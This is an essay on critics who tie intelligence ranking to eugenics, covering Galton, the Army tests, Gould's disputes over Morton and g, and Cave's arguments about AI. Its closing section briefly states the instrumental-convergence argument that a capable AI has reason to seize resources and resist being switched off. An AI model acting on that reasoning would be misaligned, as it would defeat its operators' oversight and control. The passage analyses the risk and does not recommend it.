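# Ranking minds by intelligence: the critics who link it to eugenics and hierarchy

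## How intelligence became a scale for ranking people

Intelligence testing took shape in the early twentieth century, and many of the psychologists who built it also campaigned for eugenics, the programme of improving a human population by influencing who has children or which traits they inherit. Three critiques start from that overlap. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the measurement is unsound because no single number captures a mind. The philosopher Stephen Cave takes no side on the measurement in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He argues that the concept of intelligence has a political history of being used to justify some people ruling others, and that this history still influences debates about artificial intelligence (AI). In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru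 and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace back to eugenics the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the mental tasks people can do.

### From Aristotle to Galton

Cave's history starts in Greece. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle held that "from the hour of their birth" some people are suited to rule and others to subjection, and that reason marks out the rulers. Whoever lacks it "is a slave by nature". He ranked men who work with their minds above men who work with their bodies, men in general above women, and humans above other animals. In his view, a natural slave can follow someone else's reasoning but cannot deliberate, while a woman can deliberate but her deliberation lacks authority. He also thought the people at the bottom were better off under a master. His teacher Plato had wanted philosophers to rule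 too, but in a new kind of state, whereas Aristotle was defending the slavery and the households that Greeks already had.

For most of the next two thousand years, European Christians valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed their thrones from God or by birth. The history from there to the IQ test is therefore not continuous, and Cave does not claim it is. In Cave's account, the old argument returned when people had a use for it. Republicans wanted something to replace hereditary rule, and Thomas Jefferson called the replacement "a natural aristocracy". European colonisers wanted to justify conquest and enslavement. By the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, nearly every European or North American thinker who wrote about race asserted that white people were mentally superior, and they disagreed over whether this supposed superiority came from culture or biology. Some tried to prove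 it by measuring skulls.

Before anyone could build a test, the idea of mind also had to change. Earlier thinkers had often treated mind as something all humans possess equally and wholly, at least at birth, but ranking people by a faculty requires thinking that some have more of it than others.

Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, made the first systematic attempt to measure that faculty. For *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he collected the family trees of judges, statesmen, scientists and other eminent men and counted their eminent relatives. He found far more than chance would produce, and more among close relatives than distant ones. He concluded that mental ability is inherited and determines who succeeds. His evidence was weaker than he thought, because a judge's son benefited from his father's money and acquaintances and the schooling his father provided,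 and a family tree cannot separate the effects of these advantages from those of inherited traits.

Galton also put whole races on the scale. He assumed that ability follows a bell curve, cut the curve into equal grades, and judged the average African to be "some two grades below our own". *Examining Psychology's Contributions to the Belief in Racial Hierarchy*, a historical review for the American Psychological Association (APA) by Faye, Bazar and colleagues (2021), singles out this passage. Galton had no test when he wrote it and based the grades on reputation, travellers' reports and his own opinion.

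In 1883 Galton named the programme "eugenics", from a Greek word for "well-born". It was meant to give the "more suitable races or strains of blood" an advantage in numbers over the rest. Galton believed that the poor were poor because they had less ability, so he concluded that society should discourage them from having children and encourage the able to have more. This reasoning relies on two assumptions that go beyond measuring ability. The first is that the differences are inherited. The second is that a society ought to want more people who score higher, which is a value judgement that no data could supply.

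### Binet's test and what Terman made of it

Galton's programme lacked an instrument for measuring intelligence. The test that eugenicists eventually used was designed for a much narrower purpose, to find schoolchildren who had fallen so far behind that they needed special teaching. The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his student Théodore Simon published this set of short, varied tasks in 1905, after Binet had worked on mental tests for more than a decade, according to Crump Lab's textbook chapter *Intelligence testing*.

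Binet and Simon made the results easy to read by using mental age, an idea they worked out fully in a 1908 revision. A child's mental age is the age at which a typical child can do the same tasks. An eight-year-old who can do only what most six-year-olds can do has a mental age of six, so a teacher can see that the child is about two years behind. Binet did not design the test to separate children who were doing well from those doing slightly better.

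Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published an expanded American version in 1916, the Stanford-Binet, and with it he popularised the intelligence quotient, or IQ. The German psychologist William Stern had suggested dividing mental age by actual age, and Terman multiplied the result by 100:

IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

The eight-year-old with a mental age of six has an IQ of 75. A classmate of the same age with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125. The arithmetic is trivial, but it changed what the test was for. A delay of two years concerns only the child who has one, whereas a quotient gives every child a number and puts all of the numbers on one line. Terman also added harder tasks, so that the scale reached up to able adults. (Test makers later dropped the division, which breaks down for grown-ups: nobody expects a forty-year-old to solve puzzles twice as well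 as a twenty-year-old. An IQ today is a score that places a person relative to others of the same age, with the average set at 100.)

Terman predicted that proper experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence", and he worried in print about the "unusually prolific breeding" of people he considered inferior. Faye and colleagues describe how he used score differences to argue for separate schooling that would turn Black, Mexican American and Native American children into "efficient workers". Schools in mainly Mexican American districts of the Southwest adopted this approach.

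A second line of work gave psychologists a theoretical reason to believe one scale was enough. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in each of the others, even those with little obvious in common. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, affected performance on every test, and that each test also drew on a skill specific to it. On this account, a child good at both Latin and arithmetic would owe this partly to g and partly to a separate skill in each subject.

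g and IQ are different things. An IQ is one person's score on a test. g is a statistical summary of how scores on many tests go together across many people, and a good IQ test is one whose scores track it closely. Psychologists have found Spearman's pattern again and again since 1904. What the pattern stands for, whether some real property of brains or only a convenient average, is the point on which Gould built much of his case. For the early testers it had a practical consequence that Spearman called "the indifference of the indicator": if nearly any task that takes mental effort draws on g, then a tester can swap words for mazes and still claim to measure the same thing.

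### The Army tests and Brigham's ranking

Psychologists got the chance to test that on a huge scale in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War. Robert Yerkes, then president of the APA, persuaded the Army to let them examine its recruits, and they tested about 1.75 million men. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019) describe the testing in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test*. Men who could read and write English took a written test, the Army Alpha. Those who could not took the Army Beta, in which examiners explained the tasks mostly by pantomime. The Beta had seven timed parts, including tracing a path through mazes, counting the cubes in a drawing and filling in missing parts of pictures. Between April 1918 and January 1919, 483,469 men took it. The examiners converted each man's total score into a grade from A to D-minus, and the roughly 5 per cent who did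 very badly went on to an individual examination such as the Stanford-Binet.

The grades had little effect on the soldiers. Some commanding officers ignored them, and others used them to spread high and low scorers evenly between units. Warne and colleagues report that the Army discharged 0.5 per cent of the men examined and sent a little over 1 per cent to labour units or special training battalions, and that it dismissed nobody on test scores alone.

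The data were used for longer than the grades. White recruits born in America scored highest on average, and Black recruits, especially those from the South, scored lowest. The psychologists classed 89 per cent of the Black recruits as "morons", then a technical term for adults with a mental age of roughly eight to twelve. Faye and colleagues attribute the pattern to culturally biased questions and procedures. Gould criticised the Beta on similar grounds, though Warne and colleagues dispute his criticism. Even a well-made test could not have shown that the gaps were inborn, because groups that differed in schooling, language and time in the country would have scored differently whatever their heredity.

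Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army programme, drew the hereditary conclusion anyway. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), he sorted Europeans into three supposed races, Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean. He ranked Nordics as the most intelligent Americans and Black Americans as the least, with the Alpine and Mediterranean types in between, nearer the bottom. Brigham was concerned with immigration from the start. Yerkes wrote in the foreword that questions from Charles W. Gould, a writer on race and immigration (not the later critic), had led Brigham to re-examine the Army data.

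Brigham retracted his analysis in 1930, admitting that it had no foundation and that existing tests could not support comparisons between national or racial groups. The retraction was unusually complete, and he knew the data as well as anybody. By then he had created the Scholastic Aptitude Test, or SAT, for college admissions. Cave writes that Brigham designed it to keep the Ivy League universities mostly white, but offers no evidence for the motive.

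Terman, Yerkes and Brigham were not fringe figures. Faye and colleagues cite a count showing that 31 presidents of the APA between 1892 and 1947 held leading positions in eugenics organisations at some point in their careers. That is strong evidence about the profession, but it does not settle whether the tests measured anything, since people with ugly aims can build a test that works.

### Eugenics in law

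Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. *A History of Eugenics in the Class Struggle*, published by the activist magazine Science for the People, counts twenty-four states that passed such laws in the early decades of the century. The total later rose above thirty. The laws usually targeted people in prisons and asylums and people whom officials called "feebleminded". Faye and colleagues say 35,000 people had been sterilised by 1930, though other tallies reach that number only around 1940. The victims included immigrants, Black and Native Americans, poor white people and people with disabilities.

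In 1914 a committee of the American Breeders Association, on which Henry Goddard represented psychology, recommended segregation and sterilisation as the best means of protecting the nation's "blood". The committee asked psychologists for standards and tests to identify whom to sterilise. Goddard had brought Binet's scale to America, and he and his colleagues used it to decide who was feebleminded.

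In *Buck v. Bell*, decided on 2 May 1927, the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman from a poor white family. Virginia had committed her to a state institution as feebleminded after examiners gave her a mental age of nine on the Stanford-Binet test. Her mother was already an inmate, and a witness thought that Buck's baby daughter did not look quite normal, though the daughter later made her school's honour roll. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", and Virginia sterilised Buck that October.

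Immigration law is a harder case. In 1921 Congress limited yearly arrivals from each country to 3 per cent of the people from that country counted in the 1910 census, with a total ceiling of around 350,000. The Immigration Act of 1924 cut the figure to 2 per cent and used the 1890 census instead. The writer Nate Barksdale explains that this was the last census before large numbers of southern and eastern Europeans arrived, so their quotas collapsed. The act also ended almost all new immigration from Asia and later shut out most of the European Jews and other refugees trying to escape fascism, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *A Century Later, Restrictive 1924 U.S. Immigration Law Has Reverberations*.

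Eugenicists helped shape the act. Albert Johnson, its sponsor in the House of Representatives, chaired the immigration committee and appointed an "expert eugenics agent" to it, according to an article on the history site Bunk. The agent, Harry Laughlin, ran the Eugenics Record Office, the movement's main research centre. His testimony to the committee, *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, defined feeble-mindedness as a deficiency of "native mental equipment" and compared how often it occurred in different groups.

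Gould thought the test scores mattered a great deal. In *The Mismeasure of Man* he wrote that speakers in the congressional debates kept returning to the Army data, and he doubted that Congress would have imposed such harsh national quotas without those data and the eugenicists' lobbying.

The psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein examined the record and published their reply in 1983. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the main findings at Econlib (2011). The act does not mention intelligence testing. Test results came up briefly in the committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticised them, and once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, where a critic attacked them and nobody answered. The committees did not call Goddard, Terman or Yerkes to testify. Snyderman and Herrnstein also corrected the common modern claim that Goddard found more than three quarters of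 Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants to be feebleminded. He had deliberately studied a below-average group, and he said outright that his figures were not estimates for immigrants in general. In their view, the racism in early psychometrics and the racism in the act both came from the prejudices of the time, and neither caused the other.

Herrnstein was not neutral. Caplan, who accepts the historical argument, points out that Herrnstein later co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which called for immigration law to give more weight to competence and less to family ties. A search of the official record could also miss Brigham's influence, because a congressman could have absorbed his conclusions from a newspaper and never cited them. Still, Gould's claim was about the debates themselves, and the count is evidence against it. The dates also weaken his case, because Congress adopted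 national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. The book can at most help explain the harsher formula of 1924.

Eugenics may still have influenced the immigration laws, because eugenicists had other arguments besides test scores. In a doctoral dissertation, *Eugenics and the Immigration Restriction Movement in the Progressive Era*, Miller (2023) credits a movement led by eugenicists with the acts of 1917, 1921 and 1924. He disagrees with historians who see the laws mainly as a response to the number of poor arrivals. Caplan attributes the laws mostly to public opinion. Johnson's choice of Laughlin is good evidence that eugenic ideas reached the people who wrote the law. There is little evidence that IQ scores influenced them, and Cave claims more than the congressional record supports when he credits Brigham's work with helping to bring about the stricter laws.

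## Gould's case against ranking minds by a single number

*The Mismeasure of Man* is mainly about measurement, so most of it would hold up even if Gould were wrong about the Immigration Act. The book argues against biological determinism, the view that social differences between groups reflect inborn differences, and in particular against the belief that a single measured quantity, intelligence, can determine how much a person or a group is worth.

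Gould traced that belief to two fallacies. One is reification, treating an abstraction as a real thing. We use the word "intelligence" for people's varied abilities at many mental tasks, and then come to think it names something in the brain that a test could measure. The other is ranking, ordering complex variation on a single ascending scale. In his chapter on Binet, Gould instead named the two fallacies as reification and hereditarianism, the assumption that whatever people inherit is fixed, and that heredity must explain the gaps between groups if it explains some of the differences within them. He did not object to tests that find children who need help, and wrote in the same chapter that the misuse of mental tests "is not inherent in the idea of testing itself".

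The 1996 edition left most of the text unchanged and added a new introduction and several essays, the most pointed of which criticized *The Bell Curve*. In that book, Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray argued that intelligence increasingly decides who gets ahead in America. Gould replied that their argument holds only if intelligence can be expressed as a single number, can be used to rank people, is largely genetic, and is nearly unchangeable. He used height to dispute the last premise. In a poor village, tall fathers tend to have tall sons, so height is highly heritable there, yet better food could make everyone taller within a few generations. He also complained that Herrnstein and Murray drew trend lines linking IQ to outcomes such as poverty without showing how widely people scatter around those lines. He was angriest that they hardly discussed factor analysis, a family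 of methods for describing the correlations among many tests by a few underlying dimensions, although the case for g depended on it.

Gould admitted in the new introduction that his politics had motivated the book, and he defined objectivity as "fair treatment of data, not absence of preference". That is a reasonable standard for judging his best-known example.

### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, collected nearly a thousand human skulls and measured how much each one held to estimate brain size. For *Crania Americana* (1839), he and an assistant filled the skulls with seed. The results varied because seed packs down, so Morton later switched to lead shot. He published a full set of new figures in 1849. In both sets, white skulls had the largest average capacity.

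By Gould's calculation, when Morton switched from seed to shot, the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by 1.8. Because measurements with shot are hard to skew, Gould inferred that Morton had underfilled African skulls when using seed. He imagined Morton giving a large black skull a few lazy shakes, then pushing seed into a small white one with his thumb. He called this scenario plausible, but he found no sign of fraud and thought Morton had acted unconsciously. He also accused Morton of choosing subgroups to suit his expectations, and after recalculating the averages he concluded that the races hardly differed.

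Thirty years later, the anthropologists Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published, and reported the results in *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011). They found seven that he had got wrong by more than 5.5 per cent. He had overestimated three, and two of those came from people he classed as "Negro", the reverse of the bias Gould suspected.

Gould's critics had a stronger case against his own arithmetic. Gould wrote that Morton never calculated averages for separate Native American peoples, but Morton had printed such averages at least twelve times in *Crania Americana*. Gould also raised the 1849 Native American average from 79 cubic inches to 86, partly by counting only skulls that Morton had also measured with seed. He didn't apply that rule to any other group, and without it his figure would have been about 83.

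The remeasurement does not address Gould's main argument. Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, pointed out that Lewis's team checked the shot figures, which Gould had already accepted as accurate. He suspected the seed figures. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015), in *Gould on Morton, Redux*, had made the same objection and also tested whether careless measuring could explain the African jump. They repeatedly drew 18 skulls at random from the Native American skulls that Morton had measured with both seed and shot. The average rose by more than 5 cubic inches in far fewer than 1 per cent of the draws.

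That does not rule out random error, because Gould was not comparing the same set of African skulls both times. Morton had published individual seed figures only for Native American skulls, so Gould had to guess which of the other skulls were which. He compared the seed average of 29 African skulls with the shot average of only 18. Morton had borrowed some of the 1839 skulls from colleagues and never measured them again.

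Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, later reported some of the missing figures. These were seed measurements for at least 51 skulls, handwritten in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue. They allow 42 new comparisons between a skull's seed measurement and its later shot measurement.

| Group | Rise from seed to shot, Gould's estimate (cubic inches) | Average rise in skulls with both figures (cubic inches) | Skulls with both figures |
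|---|---|---|---|
| African | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 | 111 |
| Caucasian | 1.8 | 3.4 | 22 |

If Morton had been underfilling African skulls, they should have gained the most. In these figures they gained the least, though there are only five of them. The borrowed skulls are not a complete explanation either. They could account for the whole discrepancy only if the eleven African skulls missing from Gould's second average held about 73 cubic inches of seed each, about 8 less than the other eighteen. That is possible, though Gould thought it far-fetched. Mitchell concludes that the accusation could still be true but that the only relevant data don't support it, which seems right.

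Kaplan and his co-authors dispute that the averages mean anything, which Morton, Gould and Lewis's team all took for granted. Morton measured whatever skulls people sent him or dug up, and sorted them into groups that do not correspond to biological populations. Individual skulls varied 44 times as much as his races did, so small decisions about which skulls to include could change how the races ranked. Gould did catch Morton being inconsistent about this. Morton declined to give an overall Caucasian average because small Hindu and Egyptian skulls would have dominated it, yet he let small Peruvian skulls pull down the Native American average.

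Morton's use of his numbers is better evidence of bias. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had measured 248 skulls by 1836. The averages in his data, which he never calculated, fall in much the same order as Morton's, with Caucasians at the top and Africans at the bottom. Tiedemann looked at the ranges, saw that they overlapped almost entirely, and concluded that nothing in the brain justified placing Africans below Europeans. He went on to condemn the slave trade. Morton compared the averages and ignored the ranges, and neither man explained his choice. So Gould was probably wrong that Morton's measurements were biased, and right that Morton's expectations shaped his science. Gould's own recalculated averages also fail his standard of fair treatment.

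### The Army Beta

Gould made a similar charge against the psychologists who tested recruits in the First World War. He thought it "ludicrous" to believe that the Army Beta, the pantomimed test for men who could not read English, measured anything deserving the name of intelligence. The pictures required a man to know what a tennis court or a phonograph looked like. He wrote that the instructions must have left most of the men confused or terrified and that the time limits were absurd. When he gave the test to 53 Harvard undergraduates, more than half ran out of time on three of the seven parts.

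Warne and colleagues checked these claims against the Army's reports and found several inaccurate. The psychologists had tried longer time limits, but shortened them because the extra time made the test too easy to separate the men. Gould quoted a "chief tester" who said that men at the back of the room could not hear, but the quotation came from an ordinary commanding officer, whose report was the only unfavourable one of fourteen from that camp. Gould also took zero scores as proof that "vast numbers" had not understood what to do, but the share of zeros ran from 0.6 to 9.7 per cent, depending on the part of the test. Those figures come from men literate enough to take the written test as well, so they probably understate the problem. Warne's team agree with Gould that the testing rooms were often makeshift, that the examiners told Beta recruits nothing about the purpose of the test, and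 that the camps used different rules to decide who was literate.

They then gave the Beta to 205 psychology students at a university that admits nearly all applicants, and publicly registered their predictions and planned analyses before analysing the scores. They expected their students to do at least as well as Gould's, but only 14 per cent earned an A, compared with 58 per cent at Harvard. Total scores correlated 0.38 with the students' self-reported marks on the ACT, a college admissions test, and 0.14 with their self-reported college grades. The parts of the test were not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One underlying factor described the results as well as two, with the second covering the parts that involve written numbers.

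The modern results are weak support for the test, because the scores of college students who have filled in forms all their lives don't show whether a farmhand who had never held a pencil understood the pantomime. The wartime data are stronger. Beta scores correlated 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet. Among recruits with only four years of schooling, white immigrants scored slightly higher than white men born in America, which would be odd if the language barrier had made the test meaningless. Gould's word "ludicrous" is too strong, because the test measured something that other intelligence tests also measure, although schooling affected the scores a good deal. Warne's team show that the Army psychologists partly recognised this, though some still wrote of "innate" intelligence.

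Little of Gould's larger case depends on this episode. Warne, who accuses Gould of lying outright about the Beta in his Quillette article *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould*, grants that the book's main arguments would survive if a future edition dropped the passage.

### Making g disappear

Gould's argument about g, Spearman's general factor, matters most for ranking. He held that g is a product of how the analyst chooses to draw the axes.

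Suppose many people take two verbal tests and two spatial tests. The verbal tests correlate 0.7 with each other, as do the spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates 0.3 with each spatial test. Principal components, the simplest kind of factor analysis, first finds the dimension that captures the most variation in scores, then the next best dimension at right angles to it. A test's loading on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension.

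Here the first component takes 57.5 per cent of the variance, and all four tests load on it at about 0.76. That looks like g. The second takes 27.5 per cent and separates the verbal tests from the spatial ones. But nothing obliges anyone to leave the axes there. Turn both by 45 degrees and the picture changes:

| | First component | Second component | Verbal factor (rotated) | Spatial factor (rotated) |
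|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Each spatial test | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Share of variance | 57.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Together, the two rotated factors explain the same 85 per cent, and neither is a general factor. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone used such rotations in the 1930s to argue for several separate mental abilities. Gould asked how g could be a thing in the head if it appears under one description and disappears under another that fits equally well.

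Carroll (1995), a psychologist who had spent much of his career on factor analysis, replied in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* that the rotation only hides the general factor. In the example, people's summed verbal scores still correlate with their summed spatial scores, at about 0.35. The rotation could not remove that correlation, which survives in the small loadings of 0.17. Those loadings are there because the method forces the two factors to be uncorrelated. Without that requirement, one axis can run through the verbal tests and the other through the spatial tests, and the two factors then correlate at about 0.43. A higher-order factor accounts for this correlation. If it bears equally on both groups, it makes up about 43 per cent of what each test shares with the others. Carroll estimated that in real batteries the figure is typically about half. Thurstone himself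 came to accept a g of this sort.

Gould knew about this. He called second-order g "a fancier way" of saying that nearly all mental tests correlate positively, and claimed that it rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in the scores. The second claim was plainly wrong. The first is closer to the truth than Carroll allowed, since the higher-order factor does restate the positive correlations. But those correlations are a fact about people and remain under any choice of axes, which is a problem for Gould.

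Carroll rejected the charge of reification. He wrote that factors are dimensions that help to explain what we observe, much like mass or force in physics, and that factor analysis does not require anyone to mistake them for physical objects. He added that the method cannot tell us whether heredity or environment produced a factor, and that a g drawn mostly from verbal tests will lean towards verbal ability. He also noted that specialists still disagreed about whether g is one trait or a composite of several, which leaves room for a better version of Gould's objection.

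### Correlations without a common cause

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a way that mental abilities could rise together without a single common cause. They borrowed their mathematics from ecology, where species that help each other flourish together. In their mutualism model, mental abilities help each other develop as a child grows up. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation of a puzzle, and practice at reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means.

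Each ability has a limit of its own, K, which might depend on genes, nutrition or anything else. Growth in one ability also raises the others, by an amount M. Once growth settles down, the level x of the first of four abilities is

x₁ = K₁ + M₁₂x₂ + M₁₃x₃ + M₁₄x₄

and the other three follow the same pattern. Now let the limits be completely independent, so that a child's limit for one ability says nothing about the rest. Set M at 0.39 between the two verbal abilities and between the two spatial ones, and at 0.056 between any verbal and any spatial ability. If the limits vary equally, the finished abilities correlate 0.7 within each pair and 0.3 across them. These are exactly the correlations in the example above, and a factor analyst would extract the same g from them. Yet nothing in the model corresponds to a general ability that causes the rest.

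The model shows that a single cause is unnecessary, but does not rule one out. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) provides some direct evidence for the mechanism. In that study, 785 people aged 14 to 25 were tested twice. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A common cause could also be involved, and correlations measured at a single time cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

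### What IQ predicts

IQ scores do predict how people's lives go, and defenders often argue that they must therefore measure something real. *Intelligence and School Grades* (Roth, Becker and colleagues, 2015) pooled 240 samples with about 105,000 pupils and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence scores and school grades after statistical corrections. For decades the standard figure for cognitive tests and job performance was 0.51, but *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31 after finding that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that goes with the score, which is roughly 29 per cent for grades and 10 per cent for job performance. The scores are therefore useful to a school or an employer, but they leave most of the differences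 between people unexplained.

We still cannot tell what g is from its ability to predict outcomes. In the mutualism model, the sum of a child's four scores would predict school grades just as well as if a single general ability lay behind the scores. Similarly, a price index can predict wage demands even though the price level is not any single thing in the shops. Gould was wrong to treat g as an artifact of how the factor axes are placed, but inferring a single thing in the brain from a useful score requires further evidence about how the abilities develop and what they have in common.

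Carroll thought Gould had never explained what was wrong with ranking. Scientists order things by length and mass all the time, and in Carroll's view the number is misused when someone treats a higher measurement as greater human worth. Gould would have agreed that a higher score doesn't mean greater worth, which was the point of his book. But mental ability is harder to rank than length. If one person scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on verbal tests and 0.5 below on spatial ones, and another scores 0.5 above on both, their totals are identical. A newspaper would prefer the first person, and an architect's office would probably prefer the second. They rank as equals only because the test's designer gave verbal and spatial scores the same weight.

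## Cave's case that the idea of intelligence brings old hierarchies into AI

Cave's argument in *The Problem with Intelligence* is about how people have used the concept of intelligence to justify power, whatever the tests measure. It would be almost as strong if Carroll was right that g is a real dimension of human ability. Cave says this history does not discredit all mental testing. He does not want anyone to drop the word "intelligence", but he wants people who think about AI to notice that it brings this history with it.

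Cave treats intelligence as a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. Calling someone intelligent reports what they can do and also praises them, just as calling someone cruel reports how they treat people and also condemns it. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which applies the idea to IQ tests and to the benchmarks researchers use to compare AI systems, likens intelligence to health. Measuring health requires deciding which states of the body are good, and measuring intelligence requires deciding which abilities deserve credit. Some of these judgments are still better than others, since a broken leg is bad for your health on any sane definition.

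Cave covers the history from Aristotle to *The Bell Curve* in about three pages and gets some details wrong, though his larger argument still holds. He cites Gould when he writes that skull measurement had collapsed by the middle of the nineteenth century. But Gould says the practice peaked later, with the Paris surgeon Paul Broca in the 1860s and 1870s, and describes Binet measuring schoolchildren's heads around 1900 before he turned to mental tasks. In *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Cave also presents Terman's book on the Stanford-Binet as a product of the Army tests, though it came out the year before America entered the First World War.

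The computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, though they could have picked something else, such as "automata studies". Cave also claims in the interview that the name caught on because Americans already saw intelligence as the proper basis for deciding who should run things. In *Intelligence and the future of artificial intelligence* (Cave and Cammers-Goodwin, 2024), he goes further and says the term was "trying to ride that particular wave". McCarthy later said he wanted to keep clear of cybernetics, a rival field. Cave could still be right about why the public took to the name, but his explanation is a guess.

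### Five suggestions about AI

In his 2020 paper, Cave proposes five ways the history might affect debates about AI. The first is that people overrate the importance of intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and an open letter with some 8,000 signatures repeated the claim. Cave points out that eighteenth-century writers considered hard work and thrift most important, and that even Galton thought achievement required zeal and labour as well as ability. The intelligence researcher Ian Deary, a psychologist, says intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom or leadership. Hawking's claim therefore looks false, unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, in which case it means very little.

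It is harder to show that people exaggerate the importance of intelligence because of the concept's past. People who spend their careers on intelligent machines have an obvious reason to think it important. One can also doubt its value without appealing to political history. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that nobody has established that flexible, general intelligence helps a species survive over evolutionary time.

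The second suggestion, that the cult of intelligence keeps women and Black people out of technology, has the most data behind it. Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues (2015) asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities how far success in their field depends on a talent that can't be taught. The more a field's members believed that it does, the smaller the share of its PhDs that went to women, with a correlation of about −0.6. The pattern for African Americans was similar. The researchers think that people associate such talent with men, so women are put off fields that prize it or are underrated by people in them, and that a similar stereotype affects African Americans.

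The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn objected that these beliefs no longer predicted the share of women after controlling for applicants' scores on maths and verbal tests. Cimpian and Leslie replied that the variables in that analysis overlapped too much to separate their effects, and that the beliefs did predict the share of women in analyses without this problem. Data from only 30 fields may not be enough to settle the dispute. A correlation across fields also can't show whether the beliefs keep women out or develop in fields that men already dominate.

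Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard (2010) ran experiments, which are better evidence of cause. They asked 445 people with management experience to set bonuses for fictional employees. When the company's stated values stressed merit, participants gave a man more than a woman with the same evaluation, by about $46 in the first experiment. Otherwise, they tended to favour the woman. Merit is not the same as brilliance, though, since a firm can reward sales without caring who is clever. Neither study looked at AI companies. Cave adds that women held only about a fifth of the technical jobs at Google and Microsoft, but this could have many explanations. He also predicts that enthusiasm for AI will make the exclusion worse, though he offers this as a hypothesis and it is still unconfirmed.

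The third suggestion is speculative too. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, including climate change. Cave suspects that this sounds plausible because Europeans long saw intelligence and technology as the means to conquer nature. He worries that hope of a clever fix will weaken people's will to consume less. The only figure he gives, 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide from training a single model, actually came from an automated search through many model designs, and it is not evidence of anyone's motives.

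Fourth, Cave thinks newspapers worry about AI replacing lawyers because we regard intelligence as the mark of the professional class, while the people whom AI harms most are already poor or marginalised. He grants that the worry may be partly justified, and since 2020 it has gained some support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older people in the same occupations had kept their jobs. But that autumn the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole.

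Brynjolfsson's exposed occupations include software development, so concern for skilled workers was not just snobbery. But they also include customer service, which pays far less, and the losses fell on beginners, whereas Cave was writing about concern for an established elite. Employment figures can't settle Cave's complaint because they don't measure the harms described by the writers he relies on, such as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who describes officials using software to decide who gets welfare or whose children to investigate.

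### Reasons to fear a capable machine

Cave's last suggestion concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most mental tasks. Aristotle held that those with more reason should rule those with less. Cave suggests that people brought up on this idea will naturally expect a cleverer machine to enslave them. Affluent white men have the most to lose, since they have long defended their position by claiming superior intelligence. He quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that such men were "the loudest voices" on the dangers of superintelligence.

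Crawford was describing who gets heard, which can differ from who is afraid. In a Pew Research Center report from 2025, American men were more likely than women to expect AI to benefit the country. This fits poorly with Cave's explanation, because if the fear came from having a privileged position to lose, men should be more worried than women. The evidence is only indirect, since the question was about AI in general.

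A bigger difficulty is that the argument for fearing superintelligence does not depend on Aristotle's view that the wiser party has a right to rule. Someone who fears a superintelligence thinks only that it could take control, and usually thinks it would have no right to. The argument starts from the view that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are, which *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls the instrumentality thesis. If so, a very capable system could have a goal that no sensible person shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the machine is switched off. The machine therefore has a reason to take resources and resist its operators, even without any wish to dominate them.

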